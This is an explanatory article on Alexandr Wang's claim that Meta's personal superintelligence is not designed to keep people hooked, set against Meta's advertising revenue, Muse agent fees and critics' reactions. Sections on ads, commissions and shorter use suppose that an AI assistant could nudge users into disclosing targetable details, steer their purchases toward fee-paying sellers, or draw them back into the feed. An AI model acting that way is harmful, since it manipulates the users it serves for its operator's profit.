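# Alexandr Wang's claim that Meta's personal superintelligence is not meant to keep people hooked on screens

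## What did Wang say in New Delhi, and what was he promising?

Personal superintelligence is Meta's name for a highly capable AI assistant that knows a person's goals and helps pursue them, which the company wants to give everyone. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, adopted the phrase in mid-2025 and has since made it the stated aim of its very large spending on AI. The idea meets distrust because of how Meta makes money. Fortune (2025) reported that nearly all of its revenue comes from advertising on its social platforms, so the company gains when people spend longer in its apps, and an assistant that knows its users closely might be very good at keeping them there.

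On 19 February 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, addressed that distrust in a speech at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He acknowledged that some people worry Meta wants them "hooked", but said personal superintelligence has the opposite purpose. He said anyone who doubted him need not take Meta's word for it and should look at its incentives. The answer took about a minute of a speech that lasted less than ten, and its exact wording matters a good deal.

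### The speaker and the occasion

Wang, who was 29 at the time, made his name supplying training data. He founded Scale AI in 2016 as a 19-year-old student at MIT, according to Meta's short biography, *Alexandr Wang*, though Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, calls him a cofounder. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, has people mark up text, images and other material so that AI models can learn from them.

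Wang's move to Meta began with a phone call in April 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, was asking around for advice after the lukewarm reception of its Llama 4 models. They talked for about 44 minutes, as Witman recounts, and two days later Wang wrote in a long memo to Zuckerberg that, in his place, he would hire only a few very good people and be ready to start again from scratch. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, and Wang joined Meta as its first chief AI officer. He still held the post seventeen months later.

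On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg gathered Meta's AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Wang. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025), citing the internal memo, reports that it combined Meta's existing model, product and research teams with a new lab for the next generation of models. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, joined to lead AI products and applied research alongside Wang. Because Wang runs the group that builds the assistant, the account he gave in New Delhi of its purpose deserves more weight than a spokesman's would, but it does not bind Meta, which Zuckerberg controls.

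The summit lasted five days. Nolan (2026) noted in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that it was the fourth in a series of global AI summits, after Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, and the first in the Global South. At least 20 heads of state and government attended, including Emmanuel Macron and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, according to *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026). Wang was therefore talking to people with the power to regulate Meta, and he used part of his time to ask them for bold national AI strategies and warn them against "patchworks of inconsistent regulations".

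Wang was also speaking in a large market for Meta, where by his count more than half a billion people use its apps every day. In separate remarks at the same summit, quoted in The Mainstream's *Meta highlights India as key market to accelerate personal superintelligence vision* (2026), he called India one of the few countries where Meta "could scale personal superintelligence very fast".

### What Meta means by "personal superintelligence"

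Superintelligence has no agreed definition, but the term usually means, as Goldman explains, an intelligence that far exceeds people's in virtually every domain, including social skill and general wisdom. Meta added the word "personal". Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence for everyone" in the June memo, then explained the idea to the public on 30 July 2025 in an open letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*.

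The letter is short and mostly about who should direct the technology. Zuckerberg wrote that others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which people would live on a "dole of its output". He said Meta would instead give it to individuals to use for whatever they value. Everyone would have a system that helps them reach their goals, make things, have adventures, be a better friend and become the person they want to be.

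The letter says less about screens than Wang's later use of the idea might suggest. Its only forecast about how people will spend their time is that they will "spend less time in productivity software, and more time creating and connecting". Meta sells hardly any productivity software, such as word processors and spreadsheets, and its apps are for connecting people. Zuckerberg also expected people's main computing devices to be glasses that see and hear what their wearer does and "interact with us throughout the day". Such glasses might reduce the time people spend staring at phones, but people would then be wearing a Meta product all day. The letter does not raise the worry that people might get hooked, so Wang went beyond it when he addressed that worry in New Delhi.

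Wang gave examples of what a personal AI could do. It could help its user follow a plan for diet, exercise, sleep and daily routine. For someone putting on an event, it would track progress, contact venues, arrange invitations and bring up things the organiser had forgotten. It would give people who love fishing or painting, or want to travel more, time to do so and advice when needed. It could also help people "show up as a better friend". Besides handling admin, he said, it would be "an extension of you so you can be you more".

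These examples require quite different amounts of contact with the AI. Calling venues is work for a personal agent, an AI system that carries out tasks for one person, such as booking or planning, as well as answering questions. A good one could do most of the job while its user is out fishing. A health coach that tracks someone's meals, training and sleep needs daily input from that person. Both might be excellent products, but only the agent clearly reduces the time its user spends dealing with a machine.

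### The text of the speech

The fullest text of Wang's speech is Digital Watch's *Keynote-Alexandr Wang* (2026), a transcript that software made from the recording. Digital Watch warns that it may contain errors, and it does. In one sentence, Wang seems to call himself chief AI officer of MIT, and another, about tumours and leaves, breaks down into repeated phrases about the brain. The Singju Post's *Alexandr Wang’s Remarks @ AI Impact Summit (Transcript)* (2026) is cleaner and has neither error.

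The two transcripts agree on the most important sentence, apart from a single "that". In both, Wang says people worry that companies like Meta want to "get you hooked and leave you passively staring at screens". Observer's *Meta’s Controversial A.I. Chief Alexandr Wang Outlines His Superintelligence Playbook* (2026) prints the same phrase.

Benzinga (2026) misquotes Wang, ending the quotation with "leave you on screens". The error is small, but it changes the meaning considerably. In the transcripts, Wang rejects a picture of people staring passively at screens. In Benzinga's wording, he seems to reject the idea that Meta wants people on screens at all, which is a much broader denial. Business Today (2026) errs in the other direction by paraphrasing the worry as one about passive screen use, dropping the word "hooked". It also joins two of Wang's sentences with an ellipsis.

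Press reports corroborate the machine transcript, which is otherwise the only source for the sentences that follow. Benzinga quotes "the whole point of personal superintelligence is the opposite" and "take us at our incentives" word for word, and Observer reports the warning that Meta would lose customers, trust and ground to its competitors. Observer slightly misquotes another line, with "one extension of you" for "an extension of you". FinTech BizNews' *Our Vision Is Personal Superintelligence* (2026) quotes Wang as saying that trust, transparency and governance "must move as fast as the models themselves", but that sentence is not in the transcript. The closest match is a remark that governance "has to keep pace" as models improve. The line may come from a prepared text or a press release, so it is safer not to treat it as something he said on stage.

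Wang did not use the word "engagement" in the speech, so summing up his position as "Meta's AI will not maximise engagement" needs care. Digital Watch comes close to "engagement" only in the software-written summary above its transcript, which mentions people "passively engaged with screens". Wang did not speak of addiction or doomscrolling either.

### The passage, clause by clause

"I get that some people will worry", Wang began. He acknowledged the worry but did not say that anything in Meta's record justifies it. Nor did he mention the trial then under way in Los Angeles over whether Meta's business practices had fuelled social media addiction, although Observer took the remark as an apparent nod to such criticism.

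The worry as Wang put it has two parts, and either can occur without the other. Being hooked means coming back to something in a way that is hard to stop. Staring passively means taking in whatever the screen shows next. A person can be hooked on something highly active, such as a video game, or can watch a film passively and easily stop when it ends.

Neither part is quite the same as engagement, the technology industry's word for how much people use a product. Companies measure it by time spent, return visits, clicks or messages. Engagement optimisation means designing or training a product to raise these measures. For example, a video feed may learn which clips keep a given person watching and show more of them. High engagement is not harmful in itself, since people also use a product a lot because it is good. But the measures do not distinguish an hour that someone is glad to have spent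 from one they regret.

Wang replied that "the whole point of personal superintelligence is the opposite". He said it is about helping people to be "more active in your life", in pursuing their goals and in "deepening your relationships". The rest of this reference uses **the purpose claim** to mean his claim that personal superintelligence exists to make people more active in their lives, not to keep them at a screen.

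Wang contrasted "active" with "passively staring", but his sentence includes no opposite of "hooked", such as "easy to put down". This matters because an assistant can make someone more active while also raising every measure of engagement. Suppose a woman plans her sister's wedding with an AI and sends it two hundred messages over a weekend. She is pursuing a goal and, if all goes well, deepening a relationship, so Wang's claim about the product's purpose is true of her. By the ordinary measures, she is also among its most engaged users. The claim would be just as true if the AI had settled everything overnight after one instruction. A company that earns money from attention has reason to prefer the weekend of messages, and Wang's words do not rule out building for it.

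Wang also answered a worry about what "companies like Meta really want" by describing the purpose of one product. His remarks don't cover the feeds on Instagram and Facebook. The worry and the reply could both be right, because Meta might build an assistant that frees up an hour a day and still do all it can to get people to spend that hour on Instagram and Facebook.

That leaves a statement of purpose, which outsiders cannot observe directly. They can look at design choices, the targets Meta sets for its product teams, or what happens to people who use the assistant, any of which could provide evidence for or against the claim. Wang cited no such evidence, though the assistant he was describing did not yet exist.

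**The incentives.** Wang then turned to those who would not believe him. "You don't have to take us at our word", he said, "take us at our incentives". This is the incentive argument: Meta will act responsibly because people would otherwise leave for competitors. He gave it in a few quick sentences, which come to roughly this:

1. Many companies compete to offer AI.
2. A personal AI will know its user intimately, so people will "hire" Meta for the job only if it does the work responsibly.
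3. The AI therefore has to work as Meta says it does, be as safe and secure as its user needs, and help that person in life.
4. If it fails in this, "people simply won't use it", and Meta loses customers, public trust and ground to its rivals.

Wang's appeal to competition was shrewd because many people distrust Meta, and listeners don't have to trust the company to accept it. It also leaves his claim open to argument, since outsiders can study incentives but not intentions. A later section covers the economic question of whether competition has the effect he describes.

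Wang offered the argument in support of doing the work "responsibly", a word he tied to safety, security and working as advertised. He did not apply it to the purpose claim, although press reports run the two together and he may well have meant it to cover both. Wang reasoned that people stop using an assistant that does not help them, so continued use is a sign that it helps. That test works for an assistant that leaks secrets or books the wrong flight, but it fails for one that hooks people, because they keep using it. His talk of hiring and customers also fits a service that its users pay for, but users do not supply most of Meta's income.

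Wang cited several of Meta's practices as evidence that it already behaves responsibly. He said it publishes evaluation benchmarks and data, along with model cards, which describe what a model is for and how it performs. Before a release, it assesses risks, runs large-scale evaluations and does red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its faults. It then corrects those faults through further training, called fine-tuning. After a release, it can monitor "aggregate trends in how people use AI in our apps" to spot risks and improve its models.

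These safety practices are standard in the industry and worth having, but they have little to do with getting hooked. Wang did not say that Meta tests its models for compulsive use, or that its model cards report anything about it. The monitoring is the most relevant practice, because a company needs to know how long people use an assistant, how often they return and how many messages they send to find those who use it too much. These are also measures of engagement, so Meta could use the same records to reduce unhealthy use or to increase all use. The phrase "help us improve our models" is consistent with either.

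The limits of the transparency Wang described became clearer after the speech. On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from his lab, as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Meta was keeping the design and code private, a change from its earlier open-source strategy. This is consistent with what Wang said about model cards, since a company can publish one for a closed model. But outsiders who want to know how such a model treats its users have to rely on what Meta publishes or on outside tests.

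### What he did not promise

Wang did not promise that people would spend less time on Meta's apps or see fewer advertisements. He also named no way to measure whether his claim about the purpose of personal superintelligence was true, no date by which it should come true and no outside body to check it.

Wang mentioned advertising once in the speech, as something that small businesses in India make with Meta's AI tools. He also mentioned Reels, the short videos on Instagram and Facebook, which Meta's AI now translates into the viewer's language. He offered both as proof that people already get value from the company's AI, and no doubt they do. But both also serve the business that the worry is about, because ads that are easier to make bring in more advertisers, and translation gives every viewer more videos to watch.

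In the same speech, Wang made a promise that could be checked. He said that Meta would release new models during the year, with the first "in the next couple of months", and Muse Spark arrived seven weeks later. He could have made his claim about purpose just as checkable by predicting that people who use the assistant will spend fewer minutes a day on Instagram than similar people who do not, and promising that Meta will publish the figures.

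The absence of such figures from a nine-minute keynote shows little about what Meta intends, but their absence from a longer and more deliberate statement is harder to excuse. On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of several thousand words that restates the whole idea. He writes that everyone will have a personal agent that works around the clock and will "free up time for the things you enjoy", and that glasses will keep people "present in the moment". Alignment usually means making an AI system pursue the right goals, and he defines it for Meta as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours". That definition goes further than anything in Wang's speech. Taken at face value, it would forbid an assistant from steering its user towards another half hour in the app for Meta's benefit.

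In the essay, Zuckerberg repeats the incentive argument that people will not adopt agents they do not trust. He then draws a conclusion that Wang left unstated: if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This treats mass use as proof that the assistant serves its users, a standard Facebook would have met long ago because it also has billions of users.

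The essay firmly commits Meta to building a private mode in which even the company cannot see a user's information, and to having its board approve the safety criteria for releasing models. It says Meta will also offer free versions to billions of people and set the price of extra computing power by auction. The essay sets no limit on the time people spend with the agent or with Meta's other products, and it does not mention advertising.

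## How does Meta make money, and where would a personal AI fit in?

Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). That is 97.6% of the total. The rest was about $1.1 billion, mostly from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to message people on WhatsApp, and $443 million from the division that makes headsets and glasses. Both figures come from a Chinese translation of the earnings call, 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). Judging Meta by its incentives, as Wang invites people to do, therefore starts with how it earns its advertising revenue.

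### How attention becomes revenue

When someone opens Instagram, Meta's software chooses which posts and videos to show and puts ads among them. Advertisers bid in an auction for impressions, which are individual showings of an ad, and they increasingly leave the details to Meta. In Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, a 2025 interview, Zuckerberg said the goal is for a business to name the result it wants, such as new customers, and how much it will pay for it. Meta's models then predict who is likely to respond. Better predictions make each impression worth more to the advertiser.

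Meta also decides how many ads to mix in. This is the **ad load**, the number of advertisements shown per unit of use. With ad load measured in ads per minute, Meta's advertising revenue over any period is:

> daily users × minutes per user per day × days × ads per minute × price per ad

The equation is true by definition, because the terms before the price multiply to the number of impressions, and the average price per ad is revenue divided by that number. It shows which quantities Meta can try to raise, but it doesn't explain why people watch or why advertisers pay.

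Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, describes the business in much the same way. On the earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, she said two things drive revenue: offering people engaging experiences, and "our effectiveness at monetizing that engagement over time" (Meta, 2026). The first driver includes the number of users and the time they spend, and the second includes ad load and price.

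EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that ad impressions rose 10% in the third quarter from a year earlier and the average price per ad rose 14%. Together, these imply ad revenue growth of about 25%, which matches the reported 26% after allowing for rounding. Daily users rose only 3%, so the average user saw roughly 7% more ads than a year before. Li attributed that increase to both more time spent and a higher ad load.

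Higher ad prices have recently accounted for more of Meta's growth in ad revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta reported 18% more impressions and a 6% higher price per ad. For the first quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported increases of 19% in impressions and 12% in price. By the third quarter, price was growing faster than impressions. A company that wanted to depend less on people's time would need a trend like this, although the number of impressions is still rising too.

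### What a fall in minutes would cost

Meta reports growth in time spent on some of its apps, but its quarterly results do not include average minutes per user or ad load, so a worked example needs some assumptions.

| Quantity, third quarter of 2026 | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | $63.06 billion | Reported |
| Daily users | 3.64 billion | Reported average for September, assumed for the whole quarter |
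| Days | 92 | Calendar |
| Minutes per user per day, all apps | 60 | Assumed |
| Ad load | One ad every two minutes | Assumed |

Meta's revenue averages about 19 cents per user per day. Under the assumed minutes of use and ad load, each user sees 30 ads a day, which bring in about 0.63 cents each, or $6.28 per thousand. That works out to about a third of a cent per minute of use.

If average use fell from 60 minutes a day to 54, and the number of users, the ad load and the price per ad stayed the same, advertising revenue would fall by 10%, or $6.3 billion a quarter. To make up for this through price alone, the average ad price would have to rise by 11.1%, to about $6.97 per thousand. The percentage rise has to be larger than the fall because it applies to fewer ads. For a fall of any fraction *f*, the price must rise by *f*/(1 − *f*).

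The guesses about minutes and ad load do not affect these results. A 10% fall in time spent costs Meta $6.3 billion, and ad prices would have to rise 11.1% to offset it, whether people start from 60 minutes a day or 35.

Meta could easily achieve such a price rise, since its price per ad rose by more than that in the past year. But this would only keep revenue level, and investors expect growth. If impressions had fallen by 10% over the year instead of rising by 10%, the price per ad would have had to rise by about 40% to produce the same growth in advertising revenue.

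Profit would fall by a larger percentage than revenue. Xinhua reports that third-quarter operating income would have been about $22.9 billion without a one-off charge for a legal settlement. If costs stayed the same, which is another assumption, losing $6.3 billion of revenue would reduce that income by more than a quarter.

The real loss might be smaller. Advertisers would compete for fewer impressions, which should push prices up, and people might give up the minutes in which they were least likely to buy anything. The loss also depends on which users cut back. The worldwide average is about $69 per daily user per year, while Zuckerberg puts the figure for an American at "several hundreds of dollars annually" (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). An American who cuts back therefore costs Meta several times as much as an average user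 who does the same.

### What AI already does for the feeds

Meta was using AI to increase people's time in its apps well before it offered a personal agent. On the July call, Li said time spent on Instagram had grown by double digits in a year, largely because of better recommendations. Time spent watching video on Facebook was up 9%. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now process every public Reel and feed post on Instagram to identify its topic and tone, which helps Meta match posts to people.

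According to 东方财富网's translation, Li told investors that time per person on Instagram again grew by double digits in the third quarter, reaching a record, and that time spent on Facebook's Reels also reached a record. One improvement to the ranking of Instagram Reels increased viewing time by more than 4%.

Zuckerberg expects AI to make videos for Meta's feeds as well as choose them. In July he said Meta's new image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to what people already see from friends and creators.

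Li also called time spent and reshares "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". This is partly right, because people do watch more when the videos are better. But Li was treating use as a sign of benefit, as Wang did with assistants, and the argument has the same weakness. Instagram users can now adjust their recommendations by writing instructions in plain language, which gives them some control, but the results Li gave investors were mostly increases in use.

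AI has also helped Meta earn more from the time people already spend on its apps. Li said that new models for choosing and ranking ads had increased clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions, meaning purchases and other actions that advertisers want, by 15.7%.

### The cost of building it

Meta's capital spending, mainly on servers, data centres and networks, rose to $34.9 billion in the third quarter from $19.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Meta spent $72.2 billion in all of 2025. In January, it planned to spend up to $135 billion in 2026, according to *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026). By October, the planned range had risen to between $135 billion and $145 billion.

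In that quarter, Meta's capital spending equaled 55% of its advertising revenue. Free cash flow, the money left over after running costs and investment, was minus $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

Not all of this spending is for personal superintelligence. The same computers improve recommendations and ads, and Meta plans to sell AI services to other companies. But advertising is almost certainly the main source of the money. On a follow-up call in July, published by Meta (2026), Li described operating cash flow as "the primary pillar" of the company's financing, and nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from ads. In October, Zuckerberg said that cash from the core business would pay for expanding Meta's agent until the agent could pay for itself.

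For the next few years, the assistant that is meant to get people away from passive screen time will depend on money from Instagram and Facebook. Wang's claim could still be true, since companies often use an old product to fund its replacement. But a sharp drop in the time people spend on those apps would make it hard for Meta to keep spending at this rate.

### Ads and conversation data

Meta now has two products that could grow into the personal AI Wang described. One is Meta AI, the assistant built into its apps. The other is Muse, a personal agent that can browse the web, send emails and book travel, which launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. Osmonbekov reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by 21 October, and that about a quarter of them used it daily.

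The most familiar way to earn money from either would be to show ads in or beside its conversations. Muse has no ads, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). But Meta has often started a service without ads and added them once it was popular. It did this with Threads, its rival to X, and finished introducing ads there worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. It is now doing the same with Status, the part of WhatsApp where people post updates. On a call about the first quarter, Meta (2026) called the gradual increase of ads on Threads "our typical playbook" for a new service.

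A company that sells ads inside an assistant would earn more from longer use, because a longer conversation has room for more ads. The value of an ad also depends on what the conversation is about, so an ad for running shoes is worth much more next to a question about running shoes than next to an hour of talk about a bad day at work. Even so, the company has some reason to want users to ask five questions rather than one.

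Meta can also keep the conversation free of ads and use what people say in it to choose the ads they see elsewhere. It announced this for Meta AI in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that people could opt out only by not using Meta AI. Someone who asks the assistant about hiking with a bad knee may see ads for boots and knee braces on Instagram. Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026) noted that Meta may use any data people share with it to target ads, including data from a connected business Google account. Chats in the Meta AI app's Incognito Mode are an exception, because Meta cannot read them.

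Meta earns money here by knowing the user better. A single sentence about a pregnancy or a planned move may be worth far more to advertisers than a long chat about nothing much. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Fortune that the next concern was whether the chatbot would nudge people into disclosing things that make them easier to target. She was describing a risk, not something Meta AI had been caught doing. But Meta does have an incentive to encourage such disclosures, and an assistant could do so without keeping anybody talking for long.

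If Meta learned more about people, it could charge more per ad and let them spend less time in the feed without losing revenue, but it would also have a stronger reason to win that time back. The revenue equation multiplies price by minutes, so if data from conversations raised the price per ad by 11.1%, Meta could lose a tenth of people's minutes and still earn the same. Each minute in the feed would then be worth 11.1% more, so Meta would gain more than before from recovering the lost minutes.

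Meta has made a stricter promise about Muse. In its launch announcement, Meta (2026) says the agent does not share people's conversations, or the data stored with them, with the company's ad systems. This is a substantial concession, because Meta could profit from the data. But Meta could change the promise because, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, it is a policy and is not built into the system. The confidential version that Meta planned for the end of 2026 would give stronger protection, because it encrypts everything with a key that only the user holds.

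Zuckerberg has since described a way to share the data with people's consent. On the October call, according to 东方财富网's translation, he said users could connect Muse to Meta's other services to better personalise both content and ads. How much this matters will depend on how many people agree and whether Meta makes the connection feel optional.

### Commissions and business agents

Meta's main plan for making money from Muse is to charge businesses a fee when the agent helps them complete a sale. Shopping is already Muse's most common use, and the average order is over $200. Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta would start earning from Muse "somewhat sooner" than its "normal playbook". *Meta's Muse AI*, by Sunny K S, connects this with the agent's high computing costs.

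If the fee were 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a $200 order would earn Meta $10, as much as it makes from showing ads to the average daily user for 53 days. The order might take that user two minutes to request and approve, because Muse keeps working after people close the app. Charging a fee on orders fits Wang's claim better than any other part of Meta's business, because the company gets paid when the job is done, and time spent before then mostly adds to its costs.

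But Meta earns a commission only when the user buys something. Its announcement also advertises Muse as a way to get a better price for a used car or lower a bill, and a commission on sales gives Meta no incentive to help with the bill. An agent that talks its user out of buying a $200 jacket helps that person but earns Meta nothing. Commissions could lead an agent to suggest more purchases, or more expensive ones, or to favour sellers who pay the fee. Osmonbekov notes that Muse gives Meta more influence over which sellers people find. The danger in this model is that the agent steers people's choices, which takes far less time than getting them hooked.

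Meta is also building agents for sellers. More than a million businesses use them on WhatsApp and Messenger to answer customers or complete sales. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Business AI Handling 10 Million Weekly Conversations* reported that these tools' weekly conversations grew from one million at the start of 2026 to ten million by late March, and that Meta did not yet charge most businesses for them. In July, Zuckerberg said Meta would charge through a mix of subscriptions and volume-based fees, and would move towards a model in which "businesses only pay us when we achieve results for them".

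If Meta charges by volume, it earns more when businesses and customers exchange more messages, but if it charges for results, it earns the same from a sale whether it takes three messages or thirty. In July, Li gave an example of an efficient exchange. Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, uses an agent that takes customers from choosing a car to paying for it in a single conversation.

Zuckerberg wants someone's Muse to negotiate with a shop's agent without opening the shop's website. That could save shoppers a lot of tedious browsing. Meta would also be running the buyer's agent while taking a fee from the seller.

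### Subscriptions

Muse is free for most purposes, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month for people who want more. Wang told Axios that the free version would be enough for the vast majority of users, and that the paid plans help cover computing costs. Meta also has a broader subscription, Meta One, which offers extra tools and AI features across its apps. Zuckerberg announced it on the July call without giving prices, and said Meta would offer various tiers as demand grew.

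A flat monthly fee gives a company the least reason to prolong use. Once a subscriber has paid, each further request uses computing power that Meta has to pay for and brings in no more revenue, so the most profitable customer is one who uses the agent a little and is very happy with it. Meta still has some reason to encourage regular use, because people cancel services they have stopped using and are less likely to cancel ones they use out of habit. The higher tiers, which in effect charge for extra computing, also make heavy users more valuable.

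Subscriptions would bring in far less than advertising does. If all 10 million people who had set up Muse by October paid $20 a month, Meta would receive $600 million a quarter, or about 1% of its advertising revenue. Meta would need 105 million subscribers at that price to replace the revenue lost from the 10% fall in minutes in the worked example. It has enough users that it could reach that number one day, but Wang expects most people not to pay.

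### Would Meta gain from shorter use?

The argument that a personal AI would make money for Meta rests on the value of knowing what someone is about to buy. Neely (2026), in *Meta free-agent economics*, says advertisers learn what you looked at from a feed, but learn "what you were about to do" from an agent. Neely, a technology consultant in Sydney, expects Meta to keep Muse free and earn from sponsored recommendations, preferred merchants and a share of each transaction. All of these could earn more per minute than a feed does. Sponsored recommendations are still advertising, so this doesn't quite match what Wang described, but Meta would not need to keep people at a screen.

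Computing costs also give Meta a reason to keep conversations short. Muse is expensive to run, and idle conversation with it loses money unless it leads to a sale or a subscription. This reason may weaken, because Zuckerberg expects to make the agent's computing at least ten times as efficient within a year, which would make long conversations cheaper.

A personal AI could keep people on Meta's apps for longer because it would be connected to them. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April, it promised in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that Meta AI would soon have Reels, photos and posts "woven directly into your answers". Someone who asked where to eat in Lisbon could then be shown a restaurant's Reel and go on to watch others. An assistant like this is partly another way into the feed, and Meta profits when people stay there. In October, Zuckerberg counted it as a success that the time each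 person spends with Meta AI had doubled since April. A product meant to save time would not obviously do well by that measure, although people may simply be spending more time with Meta AI because a better model is useful for more things.

A rough calculation compares the app revenue Meta could lose because of an agent like Muse with the fees the agent could earn. If an American brings in $300 a year from Meta's apps, a low reading of Zuckerberg's "several hundreds", and having an agent cuts that person's time in the apps by 10%, Meta loses $30 a year. At the assumed 5% fee, three $200 orders make up for that loss, so Meta could easily afford the drop in app time for someone who shops this way.

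However, Zuckerberg says only a little over a quarter of Muse users shop with it. If the others also spent 10% less time in the apps, each shopper would have to place about twelve such orders a year to cover the loss from all users, before any computing costs. Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more per user than the apps do. At these rates, that would take over thirty orders a year from the average user, or fewer if subscriptions and advertising contributed.

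These rough calculations suggest that Meta could make money from an agent that saves people time, provided they buy a lot through it. But Meta would still have no financial reason to want them to spend that time away from its apps. It would earn ad revenue on top of commissions, so its most profitable users would be those who shop quickly through Muse and spend the time they save watching Reels.

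## How did journalists and critics respond?

Few people disputed Wang's answer when he gave it. Reporters relayed it, often below the news that Meta would release new models, and there are few named reactions from outside the company. Critics of Meta's plans have mainly responded to two texts by Zuckerberg, the letter of July 2025 and the essay of August 2026, not to Wang. Some of their objections don't apply to what he said in New Delhi, but others apply almost word for word.

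### Reactions to the speech

Observer did the most to explain why Wang raised the subject, connecting his remark to the social media addiction trial in Los Angeles. It described his appeal to competition as pragmatic but did not comment further. The only critic it quoted was Yann LeCun, who guided Meta's AI strategy for more than a decade and left in November 2025. LeCun had called Wang "young" and "inexperienced" in a Financial Times interview, but this was a criticism of Wang as a manager and did not concern screens.

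Benzinga focused its report on the worry about screen time but quoted only Wang. It also overstated his claim. Wang said a personal AI could free people to fish, paint or travel more, which Benzinga paraphrased as "meaningful activities offline". He never used the word "offline", and a reader of the report could easily think Meta had promised to get people off the internet.

Business Today also carried the passage, again without outside comment. Other Indian outlets led with what Wang was offering the country. *New AI models tailored to address local needs in India, Global South* (2026), a wire report in The Morung Express, opened with the coming models, as did People Matters, while The Pioneer's *Meta’s Wang bats for bold strategies to unlock AI’s potential* led with his advice to governments. These choices were reasonable, since a new model due within a couple of months is more newsworthy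 than most statements of good intentions.

Indian digital-rights advocates said a lot that week about the summit, but not about Wang's claim. Apar Gupta, founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, attacked the event four days before Wang spoke, in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026). DW also quoted his warning that the summit's design "treats global tech companies as equals to national governments".

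The day before the speech, *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (Sinha, 2026) described the summit as a trade event for attracting investment. Sinha, who directs European Digital Rights, also called India's new AI guidelines "as light-touch as any AI regulation can conceivably be". If that is right, Wang's incentive argument needed more scrutiny in New Delhi than it got, because India would have to rely on competition for much of what regulators do elsewhere.

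Two later pieces covered related subjects, but neither responded to what Wang said about people getting hooked. Thorbecke (2026), a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, warned in March that India could become an "open mine" for data, and urged it to make foreign developers disclose how they had evaluated their models for harms in Indian contexts. Wang had offered model cards and benchmarks, but Meta decides what goes into those. Parekh (2026), on a personal blog, answered Wang's remark about scaling personal superintelligence quickly in India by writing that India would benefit "only if scale comes with responsibility".

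### Conflict of interest

Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter drew more argument, much of it about Meta's advertising business. In *The Vagueness and Vagaries of ‘Personal Superintelligence’*, on Pixel Envy, the blogger Nick Heer wrote that he was tempted to dismiss the letter as mere words from a company that got 98% of its revenue from ads. He expected Meta to use whatever it built to serve its advertising business.

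Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, also thought the pitch suited a company whose products keep people engaged and sell ads, but its modesty struck her most. Other AI leaders talked about remaking society or unlocking the secrets of the universe, while Zuckerberg seemed to want people to "make better Reels". This is a weak criticism of Wang, because a modest assistant could do people a lot of good, and it is easier to check whether someone's diet plan worked than whether society has flourished.

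In *A Personal Read of 'Personal Superintelligence'*, Siegler went through the letter line by line and noted that Meta would gain if people spent their free time "creating and connecting". Siegler also doubted that people would have this free time, because they might spend any hours saved on more work. The same doubt applies to Wang's fishing and painting examples, which depend on people spending the saved time on leisure.

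Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, came closest among critics to the worry Wang later described. In *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas* (2025), he wrote that Meta is very good at working out what keeps people clicking and giving them a lot of it. In his account, the company judges a change by whether total time on its sites went up. Karpf cited no internal documents for this, though Meta's finance chief describes the business to investors in fairly similar terms.

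Casey Newton made a broader version of the charge in August 2026, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. Newton found that the policies Zuckerberg proposed in his essay, such as faster approval for data centres and fewer restrictions on training data, closely matched Meta's commercial interests, but allowed that the same would be true of any chief executive's essay. Wang's speech also matched those interests, on a smaller scale, when he asked governments to avoid inconsistent regulations.

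Wang practically invited this objection by telling sceptics to look at Meta's incentives. He named only competition and left out advertising, which Meta's critics had been writing about since the previous summer, so his listeners lacked some of the information they needed to follow his advice. The advertising business does not prove that he misdescribed the assistant's purpose, since companies often build useful things for mixed motives.

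### Track record

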